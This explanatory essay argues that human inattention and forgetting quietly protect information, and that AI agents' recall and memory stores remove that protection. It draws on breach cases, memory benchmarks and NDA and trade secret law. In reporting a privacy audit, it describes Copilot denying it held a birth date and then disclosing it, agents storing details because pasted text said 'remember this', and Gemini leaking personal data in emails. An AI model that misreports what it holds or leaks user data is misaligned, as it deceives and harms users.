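# Institutional safeguards that depend on human forgetfulness and inattention

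## How forgetting and inattention protect information and institutions

Organisations protect information partly through rules and partly through the limited attention and memory of their staff. Employees of large companies can usually open far more documents than they ever will. They rarely go looking, they skim what they open, and they forget most of it. Many rules on privacy, security and governance depend on these habits, though the people who wrote the rules seldom meant them to. Broad permissions work tolerably well with ordinary staff, but would be reckless if employees read thoroughly and remembered everything. The subject has become pressing because organisations now give the same permissions to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as search, files and email.

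A payroll file at Mars Canada is a fair example of information protected by people's inattention. OIPC's *P2013-ND-48* (2014), a decision by the information and privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Alberta, describes how someone put the file on a shared drive in July 2013, during a software project, so that a finance employee could use it temporarily. The file, which held pay rates, social insurance numbers and birth dates for 800 employees, stayed there without a password or encryption. For 111 days, about 350 people at a site in Ontario could open it. The company identified seven who did, all in the first week of November, and they said they had been curious. A search of their computers and mailboxes found no copies, and the decision mentions no actual harm. The commissioner still found a real risk of harm, partly because the company's audit software had not been working and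 nobody could rule out other readers.

In a larger case in North Carolina, a file with the names and Social Security numbers of about 84,860 current and former state employees sat on an internal portal from May 2020 to July 2021, according to the North Carolina Office of State Human Resources' *Resources for Data Privacy Incident*. *Current and former North Carolina state employees notified of unintended exposure* reported that more than 65,000 people had logins. In *State Employee Information Mistakenly Uploaded to Internal Website* (2021), the state said it had no evidence that anyone had opened the file except the staff who found and removed it, but it told employees in its notice that it could not rule this out.

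### Latent constraints and explicit ones

The legal scholar Harry Surden named protections of this kind in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). The paper starts from Lawrence Lessig's idea that behaviour is regulated not only by law but also by markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls "structure". All of them work by making some conduct more burdensome.

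Structural constraints can be explicit or latent. People build explicit constraints on purpose, such as a fence around a field or the encryption on a disk. Latent constraints are by-products. In 2007, for example, DNA sequencing cost too much for anyone to secretly sequence a stranger's DNA to learn about disease risks, so legislators could leave the matter alone. Here, a latent constraint is a protection that comes from the cost or difficulty of doing something, with no rule against it. An explicit control is a written rule or technical mechanism that forbids, blocks, limits or deletes, whoever or whatever does the work.

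A latent constraint can protect people better than a statute while it lasts. A statute deters through the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the chance of conviction times the punishment. Anyone who expects to gain more than that may break the law. A latent constraint prevents the conduct without police by making it too difficult or expensive.

This protection lasts only as long as the conduct it prevents remains difficult. Surden describes the loss of protection in one place as slow erosion and in another as "sudden and discontinuous". Both descriptions can be true if the difficulty falls gradually but the conduct stays rare until many people find it worth the effort. Copyright followed this pattern. Its rules were based on the assumption that copying a book was laborious, but photocopiers, personal computers and the internet removed most of the labour. Publishers have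 since tried to make copying difficult again with digital locks.

Surden compares such a loss to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature votes on it. The change goes unnoticed partly because the practical difficulty that limited the conduct was never written down, as a statute is. Officials also have no reason to ask why unwanted conduct is rare while it remains so. The absence of a law is therefore poor evidence that legislators chose to leave an interest unprotected, since they may never have had to think about it.

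Surden's remedy is to ask three questions about each new technology. What does it make easier or less expensive? What unwanted conduct did the earlier difficulty or expense limit? What else could limit that conduct without restricting good uses?

Surden's essay deals with physical and technical obstacles and does not discuss forgetting. Its argument needs little extension to cover forgetting, however, because one of its main examples already depends mostly on the limits of human attention. Searching paper court files was hard mainly because someone had to spend time travelling to the records office, requesting the files and reading thousands of pages.

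### Three human limits and their size

People can read only a small part of what they are allowed to read. This limit, bounded reading, is the easiest of the limits to measure. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. If a shared drive holds 10,000 documents of 1,000 words each, one person reading at the average speed would need about 700 hours, or more than 17 working weeks, to read them all. Scanning for a particular word is faster, at perhaps 650 words a minute by one older estimate that Brysbaert cites, but it would still take more than 250 hours, and the reader has to know the word in advance.

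Selective attention is the second limit. People who concentrate on one task miss things in plain sight, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested it on text. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to note the abnormalities, and hid an out-of-place sentence in one of the reports. For some physicians, the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the others, it was a normal eye-examination result in the middle of a passage about bones, and only 21.7% noticed. Some physicians may have seen the sentence and not bothered to write it down, so the true rates could be higher. Readers are much less likely to notice a stray fact that resembles its surroundings than one that stands out.

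Inattention protects information imperfectly, because people as a group take in somewhat more than they report noticing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran experiments with about 25,000 people online. In the first, participants judged the arms of a briefly flashed cross, and on the fourth trial an unexpected red line appeared beside it. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers asked these people to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% got it right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

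The third limit is memory decay. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment that Hermann Ebbinghaus finished in 1880. Dros, the only subject, spent some 70 hours learning lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them after intervals from 20 minutes to 31 days. They measured "savings", the share of the original effort saved in relearning. If a list takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, savings is 0.2. Dros's savings was 0.47 after 20 minutes, 0.32 after a day and 0.04 after 31 days. The last figure is unusually low. At 31 days, Ebbinghaus had 0.21, and two subjects in an earlier German replication had 0.26 and 0.20.

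People probably forget office secrets in the same pattern, quickly in the first hours and much more slowly afterwards. Someone who glances at a column of pay figures and writes nothing down has forgotten most of them by the next day. But the exact numbers for nonsense syllables don't apply to office secrets, because a colleague's salary means something to the person who sees it and may come with a grievance.

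### Why the limits multiply

An exposed fact has to pass all these limits before it does damage. Someone must find it, read it closely enough to take it in, retain it, and connect it with something else that gives it a use. For one person with access, over some fixed period, a simple model is:

chance of harm = chance found × chance read closely × chance retained × chance connected

The numbers below are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

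| Factor | Ordinary employee | Thorough reader | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 times |
| Read closely | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 times |
| Retained | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 times |
| Connected | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 times |
| Chance of harm | 0.00006 | about 0.66 | about 11,000 times |

The permissions are the same in both columns. Each limit is weak, and a rule-maker who looked at it alone would hardly call it a safeguard, but together the limits bring the risk close to zero. The 0.01 chance of finding the file is invented, but its order of magnitude is plausible, since the known figure at Mars Canada was seven people in about 350, or 2%, and the true figure may have been higher. Even with 350 employees of the kind in the table, the chance that at least one does harm is only about 2%.

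Multiplying fixed numbers assumes that the factors are independent, so that a person who finds the file is no more likely than anyone else to read it closely or remember it. But someone who goes looking for the payroll has a reason to study it, so the model overstates the protection from forgetfulness most when the information is most tempting. Suppose that the 1% who find the file have a 0.9 chance of reading it closely, a 0.8 chance of retaining it and a 0.5 chance of connecting it (these figures are also invented). The chance of harm rises 60-fold, from 0.00006 to 0.0036, and a thorough reader is then about 180 times as likely as a person to cause harm, rather than 11,000 times.

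It also assumes that harm needs all four steps and that retention means memory. In the case behind OIPC's *P2017-ND-079*, someone saved a staff spreadsheet to a server, where every employee could open it for about one day. At least two people opened it and told others. Some employees printed or saved it, so they could keep the information without remembering it, and the spreadsheet reached their union. One day was enough for the file to be found and shared, while fourteen months apparently were not in the North Carolina case. Inattention can make harm less likely, but the odds are little help in predicting what will happen to any single file.

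The first factor has the most room to rise, and it can do so without any AI. OIPC's *P2016-ND-17* (2016) concerns an employee who searched a company portal for her own name and found personal information about herself and her colleagues, in files that had been there for about a year. An AI assistant makes that kind of search routine. In *Governance in the age of AI*, Microsoft warns customers that its workplace assistant Copilot combs through all of an organisation's data, so "the old method of security through obscurity doesn't cut it". Microsoft also sells the labelling and access tools it recommends as the remedy, but the warning is unlikely to help it sell Copilot. How close AI agents come to 0.9 on the other three factors is a separate empirical question, and the answer differs by factor.

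### Silent failure

A silent failure occurs when a protection disappears even though everyone follows every written rule and no alarm goes off. For example, the developer Simon Willison (2024) imagined an employee asking the company chatbot how much everyone gets paid and getting an instant answer because the document permissions were too loose. He called this a problem with AI systems "caused by them working exactly as advertised".

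An ordinary security fault is different, even when it lasts for years. OIPC's *P2017-ND-077* (2017) describes a company that lost the permission settings on its shared drives when it moved them to a new server. Employees may have been able to open files about the entire workforce from January 2015 to February 2017. Many never saw the folders, which did not appear among their network drives. The company had kept no detailed access log, so it could not tell whether anyone had looked. An explicit control had failed, but a latent constraint still gave some protection. An auditor would have found the fault quickly by comparing the actual permissions with the intended ones.

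After a silent failure, the same auditor finds nothing wrong, because the permissions match the policy and the access log, if there is one, lists only authorised access. Only the latent constraint has gone, and no document ever listed it as a safeguard. The organisation learns of the loss when harm occurs, if someone can trace the harm to its source.

### What the same limits cost

Losing human inattention does not always reduce safety, because inattention can also lead to mistakes. *Don't blink*, for example, is a study of medical error. In a better-known experiment, which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts, researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those had looked straight at it. *Inattentional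 blindness in medicine* covers similar experiments in which the unexpected object was a large breast mass, which could seriously harm a patient if missed.

Forgetting and inattention also harm institutions. An auditor overlooks a false invoice because it resembles the many honest ones around it, much as the physicians overlooked the eye examination. A department forgets why it adopted a precaution once the people who remember the accident have retired. The North Carolina file was discovered only when the state searched its whole network for personal information.

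Surden acknowledges that latent constraints hold back harmless and useful conduct along with the harmful kind, so copying an old constraint exactly would lose much of the benefit of a new technology. Surden therefore proposes a rule of "least constraint", which restricts conduct known to be undesirable and permits the rest. Under this rule, a company that gives an AI agent access to all its files would let the agent look for duplicate payments and exposed personal data, but bar it from telling one employee what another earns.

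## What AI agents retain, notice and lose

The best current AI models come close to perfect recall of the text in their context window. Between sessions, agents save only a small part of what they process, and they often fail to use what they saved. The systems around an agent usually keep far more than the agent does, and they keep it word for word.

### Six places where information can survive

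| Place | What it holds | How the information comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text in front of the model: instructions, the conversation so far, files the agent has opened | The model reads it while producing an answer |
| Persistent memory | Facts or notes saved in one session for use in later ones | Software adds some or all of the notes to the context |
| Chat history | Transcripts of earlier conversations | A user scrolls back, or the agent searches them |
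| Tool and audit logs | A record of searches, commands and opened files, sometimes with the results | An administrator searches by user, date or word |
| Backups | Copies of the other stores as they stood on some date | An administrator restores the copy |
| Model weights | The numbers that training adjusts, in which some facts leave a trace | The model may reproduce a fact when prompted, but nobody can look it up |

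Ordinary use of an agent does not change the model's weights, though its operator may later train a model on the conversations. Information stored outside the model can affect an answer only after software copies it into the context, so the agent's answers depend heavily on how the software selects what to copy.

One common design for persistent memory turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then returns the passages closest to the user's request. Other designs keep a running summary, or a graph of people and things and their relations. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared these designs using a small model. For questions about something from many sessions earlier, the embedding search put the right passage among its top five results 57% of the time. Summaries, the graph and a simple window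 of recent text found it at most 0.5% of the time.

An agent's context has a limited size. When it fills up during a long task, the software has usually replaced the older text with a summary, which can leave out details such as why an earlier repair failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer method for the company's coding tool, Codex. The agent keeps notes and can also search the full text of its earlier contexts, including the output of its tools, to recover details missing from its notes.

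### Reading what is in front of them

Agents differ most from people in how well they find things in long texts. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take an average adult more than 50 hours to read.

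*Context Rot*, a study by Chroma, which sells search databases, found that older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 became less reliable as their input grew. For simple lookups, the advice from that period that AI misses things in long documents, as people do, has recently become out of date.

These safeguards may still hold for harder tasks. Agentpedia cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on a test that gives the model a long list of links between points. When asked which points link directly to a given one, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens. When it had to follow the links outward step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Connecting scattered facts, the last step towards harm, is therefore harder for the model than finding them.

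These tests also specify what the model should look for. The physicians who overlooked an eye examination in a passage about bones had no such hint, so the scores are weaker evidence of whether a model would notice a stray fact while doing something else.

Even a context window of a million tokens is small compared with an office archive. The shared drive of 10,000 documents that would take a person 17 weeks to read would fill that window more than 13 times. An agent therefore has to search the drive or take notes as it reads, and it can lose information either way.

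### What agents save between sessions

Agents save little when they have to decide what is worth keeping. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 50,961 generated conversations and 61,210 questions that could be answered from them. Each model worked through a user's sessions in order, extracting what seemed worth remembering and adding and deleting entries as circumstances changed. It later retrieved up to 16 entries to answer each question.

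When the researchers supplied the right entries, the models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When the models had to use the memories they had built, the 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 47.7%, and the four proprietary ones averaged 57.4%.

Much of the information never got into memory. In a separate test of this first step, the open-weight models captured 15.1% of the entries that human reviewers had approved, and the proprietary models captured 18.3%. The models were better at capturing rules about how the agent should work than facts about the user, and they were worst at capturing passing events. About four in five of their deletions removed something that should have stayed.

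The final scores partly reflect caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured more than any other model, at 24.3%, but answered only 42.4% of the questions correctly, partly because it declined to answer a similar share. The 20 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude. There is little public evidence on the newest models' persistent memory. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder scored 85.6 on an internal Meta test, compared with 81.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Meta's description does not give the number of questions, and the scores are not directly comparable with those in *DyadMem*.

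A low capture rate differs from human forgetting in its pattern over time. People forget most of a list within a day. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent that kept its memory as text and rewrote it over ten nights could answer between 59% and 89% of questions about earlier material, with no downward trend as the material aged. People who study a list of related words also "remember" an obvious word that was missing from it about as often as they remember the real ones, but the agent never made this error.

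Other agents do recall facts less reliably as those facts get older. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested recall of the same facts at eight points in a growing history of conversations. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the whole history in its context, averaged 52.3% at the first two points and 32.6% at the last two. The original words were still in the context, but there was more text around them and some facts had since changed. A better model or a better question could still recover the information, whereas an employee who has forgotten a figure usually can't get it back by thinking harder.

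### Having a fact and using it

An agent can have the right fact in its context and still not act on it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance that depended on earlier sessions. In the hardest tasks, a fact changed between sessions. A customer might agree to a refund, renegotiate the amount in a later session and then ask the agent to pay. Only the latest amount counted as correct.

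With an embedding search, the correct value reached the context in 55 episodes, and the agent, which ran on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, acted on it in 30 of them. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because the automatic scoring missed some values that the agent had reformatted. The search returned old and new values together, without dates, which was part of the problem. Memories that overwrote the old value were much more reliable. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern in a smaller check on customer support, completing 75% of the tasks with the embedding search and all of them with an overwriting memory.

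Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the tasks in the same check, even with full transcripts of the earlier sessions, but it failed for a different reason. It quoted the remembered amounts, then declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation because the only evidence for the new figure was the customer's word. A careful employee would arguably do the same, but the agent had already repeated an amount that someone might have wanted kept confidential.

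Other failures occur when an agent searches its memory. In one example from *Keep It InMind* (2026), a memory store contains the fact that a user has a cat, and the user asks about lilies, which are toxic to cats. The search returns notes that resemble the request, and a note about a cat does not resemble a question about flowers. Searching for facts about the user that could make lilies dangerous also fails. The agent finds the note only if it first thinks of cats and searches for whether the user has one.

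However, the main problem is often how agents use information, not whether they can retrieve it. When the memory systems in *MemTrace* failed, the evidence they needed was available about ten times as often as it was missing. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which a memory system could state a user's preference when asked but ignored it during a task. Some of these failures persisted after the researchers put the preference, such as a pollen allergy, directly into the context.

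These weaknesses give some protection against accidents. An agent drafting a report may never connect a colleague's medical leave with a reorganisation plan it read last month. But they give little protection against a curious person, who can ask the agent about the colleague by name.

### What users can see and delete

The fullest evidence on commercial products comes from *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026). The researchers used free accounts in June and July 2026 to audit ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, from blood type to bankruptcy, and chose unusual values so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a guess.

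Over about 3,800 sessions, the researchers' software fed these details to the agents and then questioned them. In one set of conversations, the imaginary users mentioned the details while asking for help and never asked the agent to remember anything. In the other, they pasted text, such as an email, that contained phrases like "remember this". The researchers then checked each agent's memory page, asked what it remembered in general, and asked about every attribute separately. They also tried adversarial prompts, such as claiming that the answer was urgent.

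The table shows the results for conversations that included no request to remember. The third column is from tests run after the researchers deleted the chat history but left the persistent memory in place. The last column is from tests run after they deleted both and waited 48 hours.

| Agent | Attributes stored | Shown on memory page | Direct questions that revealed the attribute, before deletion | After deletion |
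|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | about 59% | 39% | about 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the listed attributes than the memory pages showed. The gap was 35 points for Copilot and zero for Claude. A user who finds nothing sensitive on the memory page may therefore be wrong about what the agent has stored. Asking the agent is not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked Copilot directly about one user's birth date, it replied that it did not have it, then gave the date in response to an adversarial prompt.

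Pasted text made most of the agents store more. Copilot's share rose from 40% to 65%. Claude stored no identifiers from the first set of conversations but half of those from the second, including phone numbers and legal names. The agents evidently treated words in a pasted document as a request from the user.

Every agent still disclosed some information after the researchers had deleted everything they could. The average disclosure rate across all the tests was 2.1% for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, because some attributes, such as relationship status, have few possible values. But they are a poor explanation for ChatGPT mentioning a user's ulcerative colitis or the approval of a work visa. For Copilot, deletion made almost no difference after the ordinary conversations but cut disclosure from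 33% to 2% after the pasted text. The researchers could see only the agents' answers, so they could not tell where the information had survived.

The last test examined whether remembered information could reach an outside recipient through Gemini, the only one of the five that would send emails by itself. The researchers counted an attribute as leaked if it appeared in the email that arrived but nowhere in the session that produced it. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. The test assumed adversarial or careless prompts, so 31.9% is not an estimate for everyday email. The audit used two invented people and free accounts, so the results don't show how common any of these problems are among paying customers, but they show that the problems occur in products with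 many millions of users.

### What the operator can retrieve

An operator may still be able to retrieve information that its agent fails to recall. The models in *DyadMem* captured less than a fifth of the approved entries, yet the transcripts contained all of the information. Anyone with access to a company's transcripts could find a salary figure by searching for the employee's name, whether or not the agent had saved it. The searchable contexts in Codex give the agent some of the same ability.

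Exact records are also hard to erase, because deleting one copy leaves the others. A conversation that disappears from a user's screen may remain in a log or a backup. Data is hardest to erase from a model's weights. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data-protection regulator warns that correcting or erasing personal data "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting the model. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory designs, lists safe deletion among the field's central design questions.

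An employee's memory, by contrast, fades without anyone deleting it, and the employer cannot search it or copy it to a colleague.

In the earlier model of harm, suppose that an agent has a 0.9 chance of finding an exposed fact and a 0.95 chance of reading it closely, which is about Astra's score on long texts. If its chance of retaining the fact is 0.18, the capture rate of the proprietary models in *DyadMem*, and its chance of connecting it with something else is 0.5, which is a guess, then the chance of harm is about 0.08. That is roughly 1,300 times the ordinary employee's 0.00006. If the agent can search its old transcripts, retention rises to nearly 1 and the chance of harm to about 0.43. These results are only rough, because the inputs come from different models and tests and one is a guess. Even an agent that retains little removes most of the old protection, because it finds and reads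 so much more than an employee does. An agent that finds a salary and reveals it in the same session does not need to retain anything.

The same records can help after an exposure. A company with complete agent logs could probably tell in minutes whether an agent had opened an exposed file, which the Alberta company that lost its folder permissions could not do for its staff. But the logs may also contain a copy of the exposed information.

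## Permission to look without permission to copy

Some organisations have to show information to people who could later use it against them. A company looking for a buyer opens its contracts to a competitor, and a software firm in a patent dispute shows its code to the other side's experts. Often these readers may look at the material but not copy it, so they leave with only what they remember and soon forget most of it. This arrangement combines an explicit control, the ban on copying, with a latent constraint, the limit on how much a reader can remember. The latent constraint does not apply to an agent whose memory is a stored file.

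### How residuals clauses rely on memory

Companies that share secrets usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), under which the recipient may use the information only for an agreed purpose. A residuals clause makes an exception for what people remember. The sample clause in *Strategic Considerations for Non-Disclosure Agreements Part II* (Stellman and Achtsam, 2022) allows the recipient to use "residuals" for any purpose. It defines these as "information in non-tangible form" that people with access to the confidential material may remember "in their unaided memories". The recipient does not have to keep those people off particular projects or pay royalties on their work.

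Recipients ask for the clause because people can't sort their knowledge by where they got it. Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs. Feedback Licenses* gives the example of software developers who pick up techniques while working for one client and would naturally use them for the next. Without the clause, the developers' employer risks a lawsuit whenever its later work resembles something a client showed it.

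*Can't Get It Out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) recounts a case that shows the risk is real. The Stutz Motor Car Company reviewed an inventor's car designs and returned them, indicating that it would not use them, but later built a car with some of the same features. The chief engineer denied copying, but in 1932 a US appeals court held that even "unconscious assimilation" of the designs would make the company liable. A broad residuals clause might well have protected Stutz.

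Owners of secrets have good reason to resist such clauses. The law firm Venable advises sellers to do so in *Residual Clauses in an NDA for M&A Transactions* (2018), which compares two versions used in merger talks. Under the narrow version, a would-be buyer may use only its improved "overall knowledge and understanding" of the industry, and only internally. Its people must not have memorised this knowledge deliberately, and they must be able to recall it without going back to the documents. The broad version lets the buyer use anything that people with access remember, for any purpose, even if they memorised it deliberately.

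Without the ban on deliberate memorisation, a visitor could learn a price list by heart and write it down later. But the ban is hard to enforce. Morgan Lewis notes that it can be difficult to prove whether someone retained a fact in unaided memory, and proving why they retained it is presumably harder. The clause also gives the owner more to prove. According to Venable, the owner must show both that the recipient used confidential information and that the clause did not permit the use. In 2017, a federal court in California found that Space Data had not adequately alleged the second point against Google.

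Owners can limit the damage by excluding patents, particular customers or their most sensitive products from the clause, or by showing those last. For everything else, they rely mainly on people remembering little.

### What "unaided memory" means for an agent

The wording of the typical clause fits an agent poorly. The clause covers what "persons" remember, and an agent is not a person. An agent's persistent memory is a file on a server, so it is hardly "non-tangible", and it is not obviously "unaided", because the agent needs software to retrieve it. On the most natural reading, the agent is consulting a written record, which residuals clauses usually exclude. Terms.Law's *AI In NDAs* (2025), a drafting guide by a California attorney, also reads such clauses as referring to human memory, not a model's.

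A recipient could still argue that the agent used only its own memory and never reopened the seller's documents. The argument is stronger for information that has entered a model's weights through training, where it is mixed with everything else the model has learned. But weights can hold something close to a copy. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026) describes an experiment with 81 copyrighted books in which researchers trained models to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in this extra training. Before the extra training, the same prompts produced almost no verbatim text. Well-known books probably appear many times in the original training data, so the result is weaker evidence about a contract that someone uploaded once.

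The ban on deliberate memorisation is no clearer. An agent saves notes because its designers built it to save useful things. All of its notes could count as deliberate for that reason, or none could, because nobody chose to memorise any particular fact. ChatGPT, for example, stored most of the personal details in the audit described earlier without being asked to.

Another difficulty is that the agent can refresh its users' memories. Suppose an executive asks an agent what a former negotiating partner charged its customers and remembers the answer that afternoon. She is now using her own memory, but only because she asked the agent, and she never has to forget the prices if she can ask again every month.

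Terms.Law offers a modernised residuals clause that permits staff to use their unaided memories but does not permit the use of AI systems "trained on" the confidential information beyond the agreed purpose. An agent that keeps notes in a file has not been trained on them, so this wording alone would not cover it. A separate clause in the same guide covers most of what is missing by treating embeddings, indexes and logs as confidential information, which the recipient generally may not keep after the agreement ends. A company that copied only the residuals clause would not have that protection.

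### The law on memorised secrets

Unless the parties agree otherwise, US trade secret law gives people much less freedom to use what they remember than a residuals clause does. The leading example is the Ohio Supreme Court's *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* (2008). Al Minor & Associates designed and ran retirement plans for about 500 clients. It hired Robert Martin as a pension analyst in 1998 without asking him to sign an employment contract or a noncompete agreement. Martin set up his own firm in 2002, while still working there, and resigned in 2003. He took no documents, but he used what he remembered to attract 15 of the company's clients.

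The trial court awarded Al Minor $25,973, the fees it would have earned from the clients, and refused an injunction. Martin argued that his former employer should not control the use of his memory, and that it could have protected itself with a contract. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled against him. The state's trade secret statute protects "information" that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The statute doesn't distinguish between written and memorised information, so the client list was still a trade secret after Martin memorised it.

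According to Metzger and Hiller's *Trade Secrets and Former Employees*, the decision was unanimous and put Ohio with most of the states that had ruled on the question under similar statutes. Georgia and Louisiana instead protected only tangible customer lists.

The opposing rule is older. Murphy, a law professor, traces it to cases such as *Peerless Pattern v. Pictorial Review* (1911), in which a New York court declined to stop a man from soliciting his former employer's customers from memory. The court said it had no power to make a man who changes jobs "wipe clean the slate of his memory". The ruling was narrower than it sounds, because it concerned a preliminary order and it was still undecided whether the customer information was secret. Early courts also did not all agree. In 1868, a Massachusetts court held an employee liable for using secret methods of making gunny cloth, although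 he carried them in his head.

The best argument for the older rule is that workers cannot unlearn what they know. Murphy points out that employers encourage staff to memorise useful information because it makes them more productive, but the same knowledge becomes a legal risk to workers who leave. Murphy cites research suggesting that about 57% of American workers definitely or probably work under an NDA. In Murphy's experience as an in-house lawyer, some agreements between companies, either of which might be sued, include residuals clauses, which allow the use of information that people remember, but the agreements that employees sign do not. Murphy would have courts consider the worker's state of mind. Someone who deliberately memorised a secret in order to take it would be liable, but someone who honestly mistook a half-remembered idea for their own would not.

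The argument against the older rule is that it rewards a good memory. York University's *Ohio Supreme Court Holds that Retained Memory Can Constitute a Trade Secret* asks how an employee with a photographic memory differs from someone reading a document. In 2008 that employee was a hypothetical and very rare person, but an ordinary agent with access to its transcripts now has the same recall. Martin took 15 of about 500 clients, and an agent could have listed them all.

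The Ohio rule still works well after this change because it applies however the information is stored. The argument for the older rule doesn't apply to agents, since an operator can delete a file and an agent has no career to protect. It still applies to people, but their AI accounts complicate it. tianpan.co's *The Agent Your New Hire Brings* (2026) points out that an employer can close a departing engineer's logins and wipe the laptop, but cannot reach the engineer's personal AI account, which may have saved the company's designs and plans. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that many workplace AI systems let users export their stored memory to another account. Some employers now cover memory exports and personal accounts in their contracts. That seems fair to workers because they can leave a file behind, unlike their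 knowledge.

Trade secret law, however, protects only information that others could not readily find out by proper means. Sprankling (2024), in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, suggests that AI may make some customer lists so easy to compile that they lose protection. But one US appeals court suggested in *Compulife v. Newman* that using a bot to collect more data than would otherwise be feasible may be improper.

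### Rooms where people may read but not copy

Some institutions control where people read confidential material as well as binding them by contract. When a US patent case turns on software, one side often has to show its source code to the other's experts. Under the Northern California federal court's model order for such cases, the experts read the code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no internet or network connection. They may not copy the code onto a recordable device, though they can request limited portions on paper. The order relies partly on people forgetting what they read, but an optional term also bars those who have seen an opponent's technical secrets from helping to draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

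On paper, the order already covers agents, because one that runs in the cloud could not work on the secured computer and one that saved notes to its own file would probably break the ban on copying. Wearable cameras are a bigger threat. An expert who filmed the screen through a pair of glasses could have an agent reconstruct the code that evening. On the other hand, if both sides let an agent inspect the code on the secured computer, they could erase its memory afterwards and perhaps even prove that nothing remained, which they could not do with an expert witness.

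Governments have used similar rooms for trade negotiations. In 2015, members of the US Congress could read the draft Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, in a guarded room in the Capitol basement. Senator Barbara Boxer told the Senate that a guard had said she could take notes but would have to hand them over when she left. A legislator who cannot keep notes will struggle to tell an outside expert a clause's exact wording, which protects the negotiators' secrecy but weakens democratic scrutiny. A hidden recorder would capture every page the reader turned, and an agent could compare the clauses with earlier drafts within minutes. An agent that stayed in the room could instead help legislators understand the text without releasing it. A guarded room protects only the copy inside it. Politicians could also read a proposed trade agreement between the US and the European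 Union only in special rooms, but Greenpeace published 248 pages of it in May 2016.

Examiners who reuse questions depend more directly on test-takers' weak memory, because thousands of strangers see the questions. In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to sit a computerised version of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools, and reconstructed questions from what they remembered. The test's owner restricted the exam and sued Kaplan.

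Pooling memories in this way takes a fair number of people. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and each candidate remembers five of them at random. After *n* candidates, the expected share of questions recovered is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so it takes 45 candidates to recover 90% of the exam. It takes more if candidates tend to remember the same striking questions, but only 18 if an organiser tells each one which questions to memorise. A candidate with a hidden camera can record the whole exam alone, and an agent can turn the recording into a study guide before the next sitting. Examiners can respond by searching candidates or by writing new questions more often, and both cost money.

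### Contract terms on AI use, storage and training

NDAs have begun to include terms about AI. TermScout, a company that reviews contracts, found in its *Contract Signals Report* (2026) that 38% of the enterprise NDAs it reviewed in the first quarter of 2026 had at least one. Among technology-sector NDAs, 27% banned using the information to train models. The figures come from contracts on TermScout's own platform and may not represent the whole market, but they suggest that most NDAs still have no AI terms.

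An NDA without such terms leaves it unclear whether the recipient may use AI to read the documents. KJK's *AI and M&A NDAs* (2026) explains that most merger NDAs allow disclosure only to "Representatives", such as employees, financing sources and professional advisers, and that an AI provider may not qualify. Uploading a contract could therefore be a breach even if nobody outside the company sees it.

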